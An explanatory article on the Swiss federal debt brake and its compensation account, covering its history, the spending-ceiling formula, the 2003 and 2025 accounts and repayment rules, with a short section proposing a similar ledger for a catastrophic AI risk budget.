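# The Swiss debt brake's compensation account, and what it offers as a model for a ledger of catastrophic AI risk

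## What is the Swiss debt brake, and why does it keep an account of past deviations?

The debt brake is a rule in Article 126 of the Federal Constitution that limits how much the Swiss federal government, known as the Confederation, may spend in a year. Voters accepted it in December 2001, and the government first applied it to the 2003 budget. According to the Federal Finance Administration's *Debt brake* (2025), the Confederation may spend only as much as it collects, after an adjustment for the ups and downs of the economy. It can therefore run a deficit in a recession and must run a surplus in a boom.

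The government also keeps a running tally, called the compensation account (in German, *Ausgleichskonto*), of how far its actual spending has departed from the yearly limit. The account is a statistic and holds no money, but a deficit in it legally obliges the government and Parliament to spend less in later years.

### The duty that did not work

Switzerland had a constitutional duty to pay down federal debt long before it had a debt brake. The two world wars had left the Confederation owing 9 billion Swiss francs (CHF), about half of gross domestic product (GDP). Ten years after the second war, the Federal Council, the country's seven-member executive, still considered this debt untenable. In 1957 it proposed a new Article 42bis, which voters accepted the next year. The article required only that the Confederation pay off the shortfall on its balance sheet, taking the state of the economy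 into account.

For a while the article seemed to work. The Confederation ran a surplus in every year of the 1960s but one. The Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Schuldenbremse* (2000), the dispatch that put the debt brake to Parliament, attributes this mainly to exceptional economic growth and very little to the article. Once growth slowed, the debt climbed from CHF 11.3 billion in 1970 to more than CHF 100 billion at the end of 1999. The worst period was 1990 to 1999, when the debt almost trebled and its share of GDP rose from 12 percent to about 26 percent.

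A long stagnation and the money the Confederation put into pension funds and federal enterprises explain part of that rise. But federal spending also grew by 4.2 percent a year over the decade, roughly twice as fast as the economy, and a good part of the yearly deficits would have remained even if the economy had been running normally.

Article 42bis did not stop this because it set no amount for any year, so no one could show that a budget broke the rule, and it attached no consequence to breaking it. Its clause about the state of the economy could also always be used as a reason to wait. In 2000 the Swiss Federal Council blamed the lack of effective implementing rules in ordinary law, and concluded more generally that provisions without sanctions have little or no effect. In its brochure *The debt brake*, the Federal Finance Administration calls the old duty a "dead letter" and an example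 of a common pattern in politics, in which everyone agrees on the principle and then finds a reason to deviate in the case at hand.

According to the Swiss Federal Council's *The Swiss debt brake* (2013), a review of the rule's first decade, two features of Swiss politics made deviation even easier. First, raising the main federal taxes requires a constitutional amendment approved by the people and the cantons (Switzerland's member states), while Parliament can usually raise spending by a simple majority. Second, accepting a deficit in a bad year is politically easier than insisting on a surplus in a good one.

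The "2001 budget target" was a stopgap from 1998. From 2001 it limited the deficit to 2 percent of receipts, and the government and Parliament had to make savings if they missed the target. But a cap on deficits never requires a surplus, so Parliament can take on new commitments while receipts are high. Their full cost shows up only in the next recession, when cutting them hurts most. The cap also tightened when receipts fell, because 2 percent of receipts was then a smaller sum. Requiring a balanced budget every year would have been worse in this respect, because it forces spending cuts or tax rises in the middle of a downturn. The government wanted a limit that moved with the economy and still kept the budget balanced over a whole economic cycle.

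### Article 126 and the vote of 2001

The five paragraphs of Article 126, in the constitution of the Swiss Confederation (1999), come to this in plain words:

1. The Confederation keeps its income and expenditure in balance over time.
2. Parliament may not approve a budget above a ceiling, which depends on expected income and the state of the economy.
3. Parliament may raise the ceiling for exceptional needs, if a majority of all the members of each chamber agrees.
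4. If spending in the final accounts turns out higher than the ceiling, the Confederation must make up for the excess in the following years.
5. Ordinary law settles the details.

The first paragraph was in the constitution before the debt brake, next to the ineffective duty to pay off the shortfall. The reform replaced that duty with the other four paragraphs. The main change is paragraph 4, which makes a missed target affect the next budget. Under the old article, it had no effect. Paragraph 5 refers to the Financial Budget Act, which sets the formula, the accounts and the repayment periods.

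Parliament passed the amendment in June 2001 by 127 votes to 64 in the larger chamber and 34 to 6 in the smaller. The opposition came mostly from the left. Dubach (2010), in *Souverän will dauerhaftes Gleichgewicht der Bundesfinanzen*, records the opponents' argument that the rule would replace political decisions with a mathematical formula, let the level of receipts determine which public tasks got done, and block extra spending while leaving tax cuts open. The last point is fair, because a tax cut lowers receipts and therefore the spending ceiling, so the adjustment falls on spending. The centre-right parties and business associations answered that Parliament had shown no discipline so far and that the debt would burden later generations.

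Swiss voters approved the debt brake on 2 December 2001 by 1,472,259 votes to 265,090, or 84.7 percent in favour. Every canton returned a majority for it, and turnout was 37.8 percent, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 2. Dezember 2001* (2002). Dubach reports from the post-vote survey that about two thirds of Social Democrat sympathisers voted yes, although the party had recommended a no.

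### How the ceiling follows the economy

The limit in paragraph 2 is the expenditure ceiling. The Financial Budget Act defines it with a short formula:

$$\text{expenditure ceiling} = \text{estimated receipts} \times \text{cyclical factor}$$

$$\text{cyclical factor} = \frac{\text{trend GDP}}{\text{actual GDP}}$$

Both GDP figures are adjusted for inflation. Economists estimate trend GDP, the level output would have without the business cycle, by smoothing the GDP series. When the economy runs below trend, the factor is above 1 and spending can exceed receipts, while above trend the factor is below 1 and spending must stay below receipts.

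If estimated receipts are CHF 60 billion and GDP is 2 percent below trend, the factor is 1/0.98, or about 1.02, and the ceiling is CHF 61.2 billion, which allows a deficit of CHF 1.2 billion. If GDP is 2 percent above trend, the factor is about 0.98, the ceiling is CHF 58.8 billion, and the Confederation has to run a surplus of CHF 1.2 billion. Federal receipts rise and fall roughly in proportion to GDP, so multiplying them by the factor gives approximately what they would have been in a normal year, and spending can follow that steadier amount.

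The structural balance is the part of the balance that the cycle does not explain, and the debt brake exists to prevent structural deficits. In the weak year above, a deficit of CHF 1.2 billion is purely cyclical, so the structural balance is zero. A deficit of CHF 2 billion in the same year would include a structural deficit of CHF 0.8 billion.

The ceiling applies only to the ordinary budget, which covers regular receipts and spending. Items that would distort it go into a separate extraordinary budget. These include one-off receipts, such as the roughly CHF 3 billion from the 1998 sale of shares in the telecoms company Swisscom, which would have raised the ceiling for a single year if counted. They also include emergency spending under paragraph 3, for events outside the government's control such as a severe recession or a natural disaster. The Financial Budget Act, translated by Gesley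 (2016) in *Switzerland* for the Law Library of Congress, requires the extra need to be at least 0.5 percent of the ceiling. Smaller shocks have to fit inside the ordinary budget. A second account, the amortisation account, has tracked the extraordinary items since 2010.

The Swiss Federal Council tested the formula on the years 1988 to 1999, using for each budget only the forecasts that officials had at the time. Under the rule, budgeted spending would have had to be about CHF 32 billion lower over the twelve years, or some 2.7 billion a year, and the yearly results would have added up to a small surplus. The simulation leaves out what cuts of that size would have done to the economy, but it gives a sense of how far the actual budgets were from sustainable.

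### What a yearly ceiling cannot catch

Every number in the formula is a forecast when Parliament votes on the budget. Receipts depend on a year that has not begun. At the time of the dispatch, definitive GDP figures arrived two years late, and nobody ever observes trend GDP. Economists could tell only long afterwards how much of the weakness of the 1990s was cyclical and how much was permanently slower growth.

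Errors in forecasting receipts can be large. In 1993 receipts were CHF 3.9 billion below budget, or about a tenth of that year's spending. In the simulation, a budget that met the ceiling exactly would still have closed 1993 with a deficit of CHF 5.7 billion. The rule would have allowed about 1.8 billion of that for the weak economy, and the rest would have been unplanned borrowing due to the shortfall in receipts. The debt brake's first budget had the same difficulty. When the Federal Council adopted its draft budget for 2003 in September 2002, it believed that the federal finances were in structural balance. Within weeks it had to cut the estimate of receipts by around CHF 1 billion, and the accounts for 2002 then showed receipts some 4 billion below that year's budget.

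If nobody kept a record of such misses and the government overestimated receipts by CHF 1 billion every year, each budget would respect the ceiling, but each year would end with CHF 1 billion more debt than the rule was meant to allow. After ten years the debt would be CHF 10 billion higher, because each new ceiling would be based on a new forecast, with no correction for earlier errors.

From 1988 to 1999, errors in forecasting receipts came fairly close to cancelling out, and the remaining bias was on the cautious side. Excluding the Swisscom sale, receipts exceeded budget by about CHF 3 billion in total, or 250 million a year. So the account was not a response to a record of optimistic forecasts. But in those years a higher forecast did not raise the legal limit on spending. Under a binding ceiling it does, and a rule that ignored past errors would reward optimism. The Swiss Federal Council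 made this point in its 2013 review, crediting the sanction on larger deficits with preventing systematic overestimation of receipts.

The compensation account keeps a running total of past deviations from the spending ceiling. After each year ends, officials recalculate the ceiling from actual receipts, compare it with the Confederation's actual spending, and add the difference to the account. If the balance is negative, later ceilings have to come down until the deficit is gone. An excess counts the same whether it came from a bad forecast or from a ministry that overspent its budget.

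The Swiss Federal Council had a second reason for wanting the account. In the 1990s, the size of a savings package depended largely on that year's forecast of receipts. If the forecast was too low, Parliament cut more than it needed to. Because the account corrects errors afterwards, less depends on any single forecast, and the Council expected this to bring savings efforts to roughly the right size.

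### A budget for catastrophic AI risk

A catastrophic AI risk budget is a fixed total probability of catastrophe that AI development may impose over a stated period. The idea comes from older safety fields, which have long set such limits. American aviation rules, for instance, allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want AI developers to work under a comparable limit, set by regulators and preferably expressed as probability times severity per unit of time. When they wrote, no developer had explicitly set one for itself.

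Such a budget can be split into yearly limits because risk accumulates. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats catastrophe as a hazard, the chance per month that it happens given that it has not happened yet. Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard $H$, and the probability of catastrophe over the period is $1 - e^{-H}$. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11 percent. A budget of 1 percent over ten years allows a hazard of roughly 0.001 a year.

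Whether a developer has stayed within 0.001 is also a matter of estimates, and these are less certain than a forecast of tax receipts. Campos and colleagues would derive them from step-by-step models of how harm could occur, with experts supplying many of the probabilities. They also expect revisions. For example, once models can take in very long texts, a model that learned nothing dangerous in training may become dangerous through the text a user gives it, so an assessment that looked only at training would need redoing. Suppose analysts estimated a year's risk at 0.001 and later revised it to 0.003. The developer would have used three years' allowance in one, but if each year's limit starts afresh, the excess is not recorded. The Swiss face the same problem with their budget, except that the Confederation eventually learns what its receipts were, whereas a year's risk can only be re-estimated.

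## How is each year's deviation calculated and booked?

Officials calculate each year's expenditure ceiling twice, once for the budget, using forecasts, and again for the compensation account, using actual receipts. The 2025 accounts show both calculations side by side.

### The accounts for 2025

The budget for 2025 assumed ordinary receipts of CHF 85,333 million and an economy running 0.6 percent below its potential, which meant a cyclical factor of 1.006. Multiplying the receipts by this factor gave a spending ceiling of CHF 85,845 million. Budgeted spending was CHF 85,816 million, just 29 million below the ceiling. These figures come from the *Botschaft zur Staatsrechnung 2025* (2026), the dispatch with which the Federal Council (*Bundesrat*) submitted the year's accounts to Parliament.

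When an amount in the approved budget turns out to be too small, the government can ask Parliament for a supplementary credit, but it has to take the ceiling into account. In 2025 supplementary credits came to 1.1 percent of budgeted spending, and 70 percent of that was a single credit of CHF 666 million for Switzerland's return to the European Union's research programme. The budget had CHF 29 million of room, so credits on this scale could stay within the ceiling only if other offices underspent or receipts exceeded the forecast.

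Some offices also spent more than their credits, by a total of 1.6 percent of the budget. The largest overrun, CHF 356 million for the cantons' share of the direct federal tax, was close to automatic, because the cantons receive 21.2 percent of that tax and it brought in more than expected. Other offices left credits worth 2.5 percent of the budget unused, including CHF 340 million for interest and CHF 239 million for armaments. Ordinary spending reached CHF 86,034 million, which was CHF 218 million more than budgeted. Spending had not exceeded the budget before since the debt brake began.

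The Swiss Parliament's Financial Budget Act (*Bundesgesetz über den eidgenössischen Finanzhaushalt*, 2005) requires officials to correct the past year's ceiling using actual ordinary receipts once Parliament has approved the accounts. They debit the difference to the compensation account if spending was higher than the corrected ceiling, and credit it if spending was lower. The Federal Council's dispatch already contains the corrected figures, so Parliament sees them before it votes.

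Receipts in 2025 were CHF 87,219 million, about 1.9 billion above the forecast. Some 1.5 billion of this was a temporary windfall from company taxes in the canton of Geneva. Profits there had been unusually high in 2022 and 2023, and the canton was also catching up on provisional tax bills that it had failed to send out for 2019 to 2024. The cyclical factor came down to 1.003. The whole calculation looks like this:

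| CHF million | Budget 2025 | Accounts 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary receipts | 85,333 | 87,219 |
| Cyclical factor | 1.006 | 1.003 |
| Expenditure ceiling | 85,845 | 87,481 |
| Ordinary spending | 85,816 | 86,034 |
| Ordinary balance | −483 | 1,185 |
| Balance permitted by the cycle | −512 | −262 |
| Structural balance | 29 | 1,446 |

The rule allowed a deficit of CHF 262 million because the economy was slightly weak. The Confederation instead had a surplus of CHF 1,185 million, so it did better than the rule required by CHF 1,446 million, the sum of the two after rounding. Subtracting spending from the recalculated ceiling gives the same result. The Confederation spent more than it had budgeted but still finished well below the ceiling, because the ceiling had risen by CHF 1.6 billion.

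Under a temporary rule in force since February 2023, officials credited the CHF 1,446 million to the amortisation account, so the compensation account stayed at CHF 20,043 million. Normally they would have credited it to the compensation account. A structural deficit would still have gone to the compensation account under the temporary rule.

### Revising the cyclical factor

The Act mentions only actual receipts for the correction, but officials also update the cyclical factor. In 2025 this halved the permitted deficit, even though the economy grew by 1.4 percent in real terms instead of the 1.7 percent assumed in the budget, and a weaker economy would normally permit a larger deficit.

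The factor changed because a revision of the national accounts in the summer of 2025 raised Swiss GDP. The new figures show a stronger recovery in 2022 and 2023, and a milder weakness in 2024, than economists had thought. The estimate of potential output also changed. The Bundesrat warns against comparing the old output gap of 0.6 percent with the new one of 0.3 percent, since they rest on different GDP series. The factor still affects the ceiling, which would have been about CHF 262 million higher at the old factor of 1.006.

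The revision did not change the previous year's entry. The 2025 accounts still list 2024 with a factor of 1.006, the value used when that year closed, although 2024 now looks less weak than it did then.

The method for estimating trend GDP has changed as well. For the first budget, officials used the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard technique for drawing a smooth line through a bumpy series. Its weakness is that the latest observation strongly affects the end of the line. When GDP drops in a recession, the estimated trend bends down with it, the gap between the two looks too small, and the rule permits too small a deficit. Officials therefore switched to a modified filter from the 2004 budget. In *The Swiss Debt Brake – Has It Been a Success?*, Beljean and Geier (2013), two economists at the Federal Finance Administration, defended that choice partly for its simplicity. They argued that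 a more sophisticated method might bring a marginal gain but would be a black box to politicians and voters, who could lose confidence in the ceiling. The 2025 accounts nevertheless take trend GDP from a production function, a model that estimates potential output from labour, capital and productivity. The State Secretariat for Economic Affairs, the government's economic policy office, runs the model.

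### The 2027 budget, before the fact

Only the forecast-based half of the calculation exists so far for 2027. According to the Federal Finance Administration's *Compliance with the debt brake* (2026), the cyclical factor is 1.007 and the rule permits an ordinary deficit of CHF 653 million. The government plans a deficit of CHF 469 million, about 185 million below the ceiling.

The factor is above 1 even though the government's forecasters expect growth to rise from 0.9 percent in 2026 to 1.6 percent in 2027, according to the Federal Finance Administration's *Federal finances at a glance*. The factor depends on the level of output compared with its trend, and an economy can grow quickly for some time before it closes the gap left by a weak period. The Swiss Federal Council considers this an advantage because the rule does not force spending cuts on an economy that has only begun to recover.

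These numbers have already changed a good deal. In February 2026 the Federal Council still expected the 2027 budget to miss the rule by around CHF 400 million, even with a savings package that Parliament went on to adopt in March. In September, *Why the Swiss federal budget is so hard to predict* (Allen, 2026) reported that a late boost to company taxes had helped turn the forecasts for 2027 positive.

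These figures may well change again, because Parliament has not yet passed the budget. On 3 December 2026 the National Council, the larger chamber, rejected it by 113 votes to 65 with 7 abstentions, after several hours of debate on about a hundred proposed amendments (*Nationalrat lehnt Voranschlag 2027 mit klarem Mehr ab*, 2026). Le News' *Swiss parliament rejects 2027 federal budget, but shutdown unlikely* (2026) attributes the defeat to an unlikely alignment of left and right. The budget now goes to the smaller chamber, the Council of States, as Schaffner (2026) reported in *Claque pour le Conseil fédéral*. Until both chambers agree, the room of 185 million applies only to the government's draft. It is also small compared with the usual uncertainty, since the error in the 2025 receipts forecast was ten times as large.

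### A debit without overspending

Suppose actual receipts for a year are CHF 82 billion and the revised factor is 1.01, so the recalculated ceiling is CHF 82.82 billion. If the Confederation spent 84.5 billion, it ran an ordinary deficit of 2.5 billion. The weak economy accounts for 0.82 billion of that. The remaining 1.68 billion is a structural deficit, which officials debit to the compensation account.

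Spending can exceed the corrected ceiling even if no office did anything wrong. Suppose the budget had forecast receipts of CHF 83.7 billion, with the same factor. The ceiling was then CHF 84.54 billion, so a budget of CHF 84.5 billion complied. Every ministry spent exactly what Parliament had approved, but receipts came in CHF 1.7 billion below the forecast, which lowered the ceiling to less than the Confederation had already spent.

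An ordinary recession should not have this effect, because the factor rises about as much as receipts fall. The effect occurs when receipts fall further than GDP does, or when economists lower their estimate of trend GDP.

In 2003, the debt brake's first year, receipts fell much further than GDP. Beljean and Geier compare that year's budget with the outcome. The budget assumed receipts of CHF 50,856 million and a cyclical factor of 1.006, which put planned spending of 51,102 million just under the ceiling. Actual receipts were 47,161 million. The factor rose to 1.018, which covered only a small part of the shortfall. Well over half of the shortfall came from the withholding tax, which the Confederation levies on dividends and interest and which taxpayers can later claim back. Its yield swings widely from year to year and does not follow economic growth, so the cyclical factor cannot correct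 for it. The recalculated ceiling was about CHF 48,010 million. The Confederation had spent 49,962 million, which was 1,140 million less than budgeted but 1,952 million over the ceiling.

### Where a credit or debit comes from

The Swiss Federal Council distinguishes three sources of a booking.

- **Forecasting errors.** Receipts or GDP turn out differently from what the budget assumed. Forecasters tend to underestimate the size of economic swings, so their errors usually produce credits in booms and debits when a downturn begins.
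- **Unused credits.** The administration spends less than Parliament approved.
- **Planned surpluses.** Parliament passes a budget below the ceiling, and the room is still there at the end of the year.

Swiss government offices regularly leave some of their credits unused. Parliament approves about 1,100 budget items one by one, and an office that needs more than an item allows must ask Parliament for it. Beljean and Geier argue that cautious officials therefore plan to stay within each limit. Most items end the year slightly underspent, and the occasional overrun is usually too small to offset the underspending.

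The published figures for 2003 and 2025 are enough to split each year's result into its parts. In the table, a positive number improves the structural balance:

| CHF million | 2003 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Room left under the ceiling in the budget | 59 | 29 |
| Error in forecasting receipts, times the budgeted factor | −3,717 | 1,897 |
| Revision of the cyclical factor | 566 | −262 |
| Spending below (+) or above (−) budget | 1,140 | −218 |
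| Structural balance | −1,952 | 1,446 |

Forecasting errors account for most of the deviation in both years, and planned surpluses for very little. The spending line for 2025 is a net figure. Offices left roughly CHF 2.1 billion of credits unused, but supplementary credits and overruns slightly exceeded this amount. Spending restraint therefore contributed nothing to the credit booked for 2025, most of which came from Geneva's tax bills.

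The compensation account records a single number for each year. A credit of a billion francs could come from a cautious Parliament, projects the administration did not get round to, or unexpectedly high tax revenue. To find out which, one has to go back to the federal accounts for that year.

### The change of 2003

The Federal Council originally planned to book unused budget credits differently. Under the dispatch of 2000, spending above the ceiling would have produced a debit in the account, but money that offices failed to spend would not have produced a credit. The Federal Council's legal reason was that a budget credit lapses if it is not used by the end of the year, and adding it to the account would have preserved it in another form. The Federal Council also hoped to set this unspent money against extraordinary spending, which had no account of its own at the time.

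Parliament changed the method in the 2003 relief programme, a package of savings that followed the slump in receipts. Since then, officials have booked the whole difference between actual spending and the recalculated ceiling, in either direction and whatever the cause. In the invented year, the corrected ceiling was CHF 82.82 billion. If Parliament had budgeted exactly that amount and offices had left 0.82 billion unspent, the current method would add 0.82 billion to the account, while the original plan would have produced no entry.

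One aim was to simplify the calculation, which is now a single subtraction. Officials no longer have to decide whether an office underspent because it saved money or because a project ran late. The other was to soften the effect of the next slump. Some spending falls automatically when receipts fall, above all the cantons' share of federal taxes. At today's share of 21.2 percent, a shortfall of CHF 1 billion in the direct federal tax also cuts federal spending by CHF 212 million. Counting that reduction lowers the debit to about CHF 790 million.

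The drawback of this simplicity is that the account no longer measures only forecasting errors, as originally intended. Habitual underspending now adds to the balance nearly every year and can hide an overly optimistic forecast.

### Who calculates and who audits

The Federal Finance Administration, part of the finance ministry, prepares the figures, the Federal Council submits them, and Parliament approves them. Since 2022, the Act has required the annual accounts to include a formal proof of compliance with the debt brake, based on receipts, the cyclical factor and spending.

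The Eidgenössische Finanzkontrolle, the federal audit office, is independent of the administration and checks the accounts every year. The debt brake was one of the main subjects of its latest audit, reported in *Umfassender Bericht über die Prüfung der Jahresrechnung des Bundes 2025* (2026). The auditors examined compliance with the rule and the resulting entries in the two control accounts. They found that the Confederation had met the requirements and booked the 1,446 million correctly, and recommended that Parliament approve the accounts. The audit did not cover the Federal Council's dispatch, which includes its commentary on the year.

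The auditors can check the receipts less thoroughly. The cantons assess and collect the direct federal tax, which brought in CHF 32.1 billion in 2025, more than a third of all federal receipts. The Eidgenössische Finanzkontrolle has no power to check whether they collect it properly and must by law rely on reports from the cantons' own auditors. Those reports run a year behind, and the law expressly excludes any review of the tax assessments. Geneva's missing tax bills, the largest cause of the 2025 surplus, arose in this cantonal part of the system.

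Even the "actual" receipts contain an estimate. Taxpayers can reclaim withholding tax long after they have paid it, so the Confederation has to estimate how much it will still have to refund. At the end of 2025 it had set aside CHF 31.6 billion for these refunds, an amount calculated with a model. The auditors checked the calculation and accepted it as the best possible estimate on the available data. When the estimate for earlier years turns out wrong, the Confederation books the correction in the current year's receipts. In 2025 such corrections lowered receipts from the tax by CHF 0.7 billion, which also lowered that year's ceiling.

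## What must happen when the account falls into deficit?

The government and Parliament must lower the expenditure ceiling in later budgets until the deficit is gone. The first paragraph of Article 17 of the Financial Budget Act requires repayment over several years, and the second sets a three-year deadline for any part of the deficit above a threshold.

### Article 17 and the 6 percent threshold

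The threshold is 6 percent of the Confederation's total spending in the past year. The Bundesrat reports total spending of CHF 87.57 billion for 2025, so the threshold is now about CHF 5.25 billion, or 0.6 percent of GDP. The threshold grows with the budget, and in 2003, when the Confederation spent about CHF 50 billion, it would have been around CHF 3 billion.

Suppose the account had closed 2025 with a deficit of CHF 7 billion. The government would have to eliminate the CHF 1.75 billion above the threshold by the end of 2028, or about CHF 580 million a year. For the other CHF 5.25 billion, the Swiss Parliament required only repayment over several years. It set no final date or minimum instalment, so a deficit of CHF 5 billion could legally last a long time.

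To repay the deficit, officials calculate the spending ceiling as usual and then subtract that year's instalment. If the Confederation keeps to the reduced ceiling, it spends less than the formula would have allowed, and the difference reduces the deficit. Unused credits and unexpectedly high receipts also reduce it. The temporary rule that now sends structural surpluses to the amortisation account would not interfere with repayment, since it applies only while the compensation account has no deficit.

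Besides paying the instalment, the Confederation has to cut spending back to the yearly ceiling, which is usually harder. If the formula allows CHF 85 billion every year and the Confederation spends 87 billion, the account falls to minus 2 billion. The next budget has to come down to 85 billion to comply with the ceiling. If Parliament repays the deficit over four years, spending has to fall further, to 84.5 billion, for all four years. Article 17 lets Parliament spread out the repayment, but the initial cut of 2 billion has to come in the next budget.

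Under the debt brake, the very next budget must eliminate any structural deficit, however large. Beljean and Geier consider this a theoretical weakness. The problem arose in the rule's first year.

### Who can enforce repayment

Article 18 of the Act makes the Federal Council responsible for finding the savings. The Council makes the cuts that are within its own authority and asks Parliament for any changes in the law that other cuts require. It may also block credits that Parliament has already approved, but it cannot withhold payments to which people have a legal claim, or money that the Confederation has made a binding promise to pay in an individual case.

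Savings at short notice tend to come from a limited part of the budget. The Swiss Federal Council noted in 2013 that social insurance benefits and the cantons' shares of federal taxes are largely protected from quick cuts, so more of the cuts fall on defence, education, research and agriculture.

If the deficit exceeds the 6 percent threshold, Parliament must decide on the Federal Council's proposed changes to the law in the same session, declare them urgent and bring them into force immediately. It can replace one saving with another, but the total amount the Federal Council proposed is binding. Voters can then demand a referendum on the urgent act under Article 165 of the constitution, in which case it lapses after a year unless they approve it.

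The debt brake articles of the Act do not give a court or any other outside body the power to order a cut. Article 189 of the constitution also bars challenges to acts of Parliament and the Federal Council before the Federal Supreme Court unless a statute makes an exception, and the debt brake articles make none. If Parliament passed a budget that ignored Article 17, nobody could ask the court to strike it down.

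The federal audit office can object publicly, but its formal role ends with an opinion and a recommendation to Parliament. It also has to judge the accounts by whatever rules Parliament has made. The Eidg. Finanzkontrolle's *Bericht der Revisionsstelle an die Finanzkommissionen der eidg. Räte* (2005) confirmed that the 2004 accounts complied with the debt brake, taking into account Parliament's transitional rules, which had raised that year's ceiling by CHF 3 billion.

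Parliament could also loosen the repayment rule, because the 6 percent threshold and the three-year deadline are in the Act and not in the constitution, although opponents could force a referendum. It already extended the deadline for the amortisation account after the Covid-19 pandemic. So the sanction depends mostly on the political risk of openly weakening a rule that 84.7 percent of voters approved.

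### Repayment in a recession

In a bad year, the ceiling normally gives the economy some support by permitting a deficit, and a repayment instalment reduces that support. With receipts of CHF 80 billion and a cyclical factor of 1.02, the ceiling is 81.6 billion, which permits a deficit of 1.6 billion. If the Confederation also owes an instalment of 1 billion, the permitted deficit falls to 0.6 billion.

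The duty to eliminate a deficit is also likely to come at a bad time, because forecasting errors tend to produce debits just as a downturn begins. The Swiss Federal Council conceded in its 2013 review that this duty could in theory conflict with the state of the economy.

Article 17 has no provision for pausing repayment. Under its first paragraph, Parliament could choose a small instalment in a bad year and a larger one later, but the three-year deadline allows much less flexibility. Parliament gave itself the power to extend the deadline for the amortisation account in special cases, but not for the compensation account. It can raise the ceiling in a severe recession, but Article 17 still requires the instalment to be deducted from the raised ceiling.

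The closest precedent is from 2003, although the pressure then came from the yearly ceiling and not from a deficit in the account. In *Estimates for the Structural Deficit in Switzerland, 2002 to 2007*, Bodmer and Geier estimate that the structural deficit that year was around CHF 3.5 billion, or 7 percent of federal spending. The debt brake required the 2004 budget to remove all of it.

The Federal Council argued that a correction of this size would make the recession significantly worse. It would also have broken another part of the constitution, which requires the Confederation to take the economic cycle into account in its tax and spending policy. Parliament therefore added a transitional provision to the Act. The provision raised the ceiling by CHF 3 billion for 2004 and reduced the extra amount by CHF 1 billion a year, so that the normal ceiling would apply again from 2007.

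In return, the Federal Council proposed savings of about CHF 3 billion compared with the financial plan for 2004 to 2006, and a second savings package followed. Before the packages took effect, the research institute BAK Basel Economics estimated that they would lower GDP by roughly 0.5 percent, even with the slower timetable.

Beljean and Geier call the episode sensible, but admit that it was technically a temporary breach, because the debt brake did not provide for a gradual adjustment. They also argue that the government restored balance faster than it would have without the rule. This is plausible, since the budget was back in structural balance by 2006, and before 2003 there was no binding target to force two savings packages in quick succession. But strong economic growth from 2004 made this much easier, and nobody can know whether Parliament would have kept to its timetable through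 a longer slump. The case does show that when strict compliance looked harmful, Parliament changed the law within a year.

### A duty that nobody has yet had to carry out

No published year-end balance of the compensation account is negative, so the repayment duty in Article 17 is untested. The balance was CHF 19.4 billion at the end of 2012, 29.0 billion at the end of 2020 and 20.0 billion at the end of 2025.

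The only real doubt concerns 2003, the account's first year. By the normal formula, the Confederation overspent its recalculated ceiling that year by CHF 1,952 million, which should have put the new account into deficit. But Parliament's decree approving the 2003 federal accounts, the Assemblée fédérale's *Arrêté fédéral I concernant le compte d'Etat de la Confédération suisse* (2004), does not mention a balance or a debit. The Swiss Federal Council later published a chart of the compensation account from 2003 to 2012, but its scale starts at zero, so it shows no deficit.

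If officials did book a deficit for 2003, it was soon gone. They credited the account with CHF 1.8 billion for 2004 because spending was that far below the temporarily raised ceiling. Spending was still about CHF 1.2 billion above what the normal formula would have allowed, so the account recorded a credit in a year of structural deficit. The equivalent decree for 2006, the Assemblée fédérale's *Arrêté fédéral I concernant le compte d'Etat de la Confédération suisse* (2007), gives a balance of CHF 6,324 million, which Parliament then reset to zero.

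Since then the Confederation has exceeded its recalculated ceiling at least twice, in 2022 and 2023, and neither overrun led to a lower ceiling. Officials simply subtracted them from the credit. The table compares what happened with what would have happened if the account had started 2022 at zero and Parliament had made no repayments:

| CHF million | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
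| Structural balance | −1,574 | −434 | 1,321 | 1,446 |
| Actual balance of the account | 20,477 | 20,043 | 20,043 | 20,043 |
| Balance after a start at zero | −1,574 | −2,008 | −687 | deficit cleared |

In the second case, Article 17 would have applied from the first overrun, and the Federal Council would have had to start planning lower ceilings. The three-year deadline would not have applied, because the deficit would have been below 6 percent of spending, or about CHF 4.9 billion in 2023. The surpluses of the next two years would have cleared the deficit anyway, and the second was due largely to the tax windfall from Geneva. A slow repayment schedule allows time for such unexpected revenue to reduce a deficit.

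If overruns continued at the 2022 rate of about CHF 1.6 billion a year, the account's present credit would last almost 13 years. Overruns on the scale of 2003, about CHF 3.4 billion a year at today's level of spending, would use it up in nearly six years. The three-year deadline would apply only after overruns totalled more than CHF 25 billion.

The credit is also far larger than forecasting errors seem to require. In 2013, the Swiss Federal Council gave 6 percent of the ceiling as an example of how much the account should hold in reserve against such errors. The credit is now 23 percent of a year's spending.

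This weakens the account as a deterrent to optimistic forecasts. If the Federal Council now overestimated receipts by CHF 1 billion every year, each budget could be about a billion too large, and for some twenty years the only legal consequence would be a smaller credit. Parliament and the public would see the yearly debits in the accounts, and the embarrassment might stop the overestimates even though Article 17 would not.

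But the credit can only shrink or stay level as long as structural surpluses go to the amortisation account. Under the Act, this temporary rule could remain in force until 2040.

### The yearly ceiling still binds

A government with CHF 20 billion of credit in the account still has to cut a draft budget that exceeds the yearly ceiling, because the credit does not raise the ceiling. The ceiling limits what Parliament may approve for the coming year, while Article 17 concerns past overruns.

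The 2027 budget shows how strict this is. Without the savings package that Parliament adopted in March 2026, the Bundesrat expected the budget to exceed the ceiling by about CHF 2 billion. The business federation economiesuisse's *Federal Council announces austerity measures after EP27* (2026) put the gap that remained after the package at CHF 600 million. It reported that the government would close this gap with targeted measures and across-the-board cuts to spending that was not legally committed. The government could not use any of the account's credit to close the gap, even though the credit was more than thirty times as large.

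So the two parts of the rule currently have very different force. Parliament has to meet the ceiling when it votes on a budget, and this regularly causes painful arguments. If spending then turns out too high for actual receipts, there is a large cushion and no immediate consequence. The debt brake's good record since 2003 is therefore evidence that the ceiling works, but it provides little evidence about whether Parliament would repay a real deficit in the account.

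### The German and European control accounts

Germany adopted a similar account in 2009, along with its own debt brake. Its control account (*Kontrollkonto*) records how far actual federal borrowing departs from the permitted amount. Article 115 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, requires the government to reduce debits above 1.5 percent of GDP in a way that suits the economic cycle.

The statute that implements Article 115 sets a lower threshold of 1 percent of GDP. Above that level, the federal government's structural borrowing limit for the next year falls by the excess, up to 0.35 percent of GDP. That is the entire normal limit, so repayment can reduce it to zero but cannot require a structural surplus. The reduction applies only in years when the economy is improving relative to its potential output.

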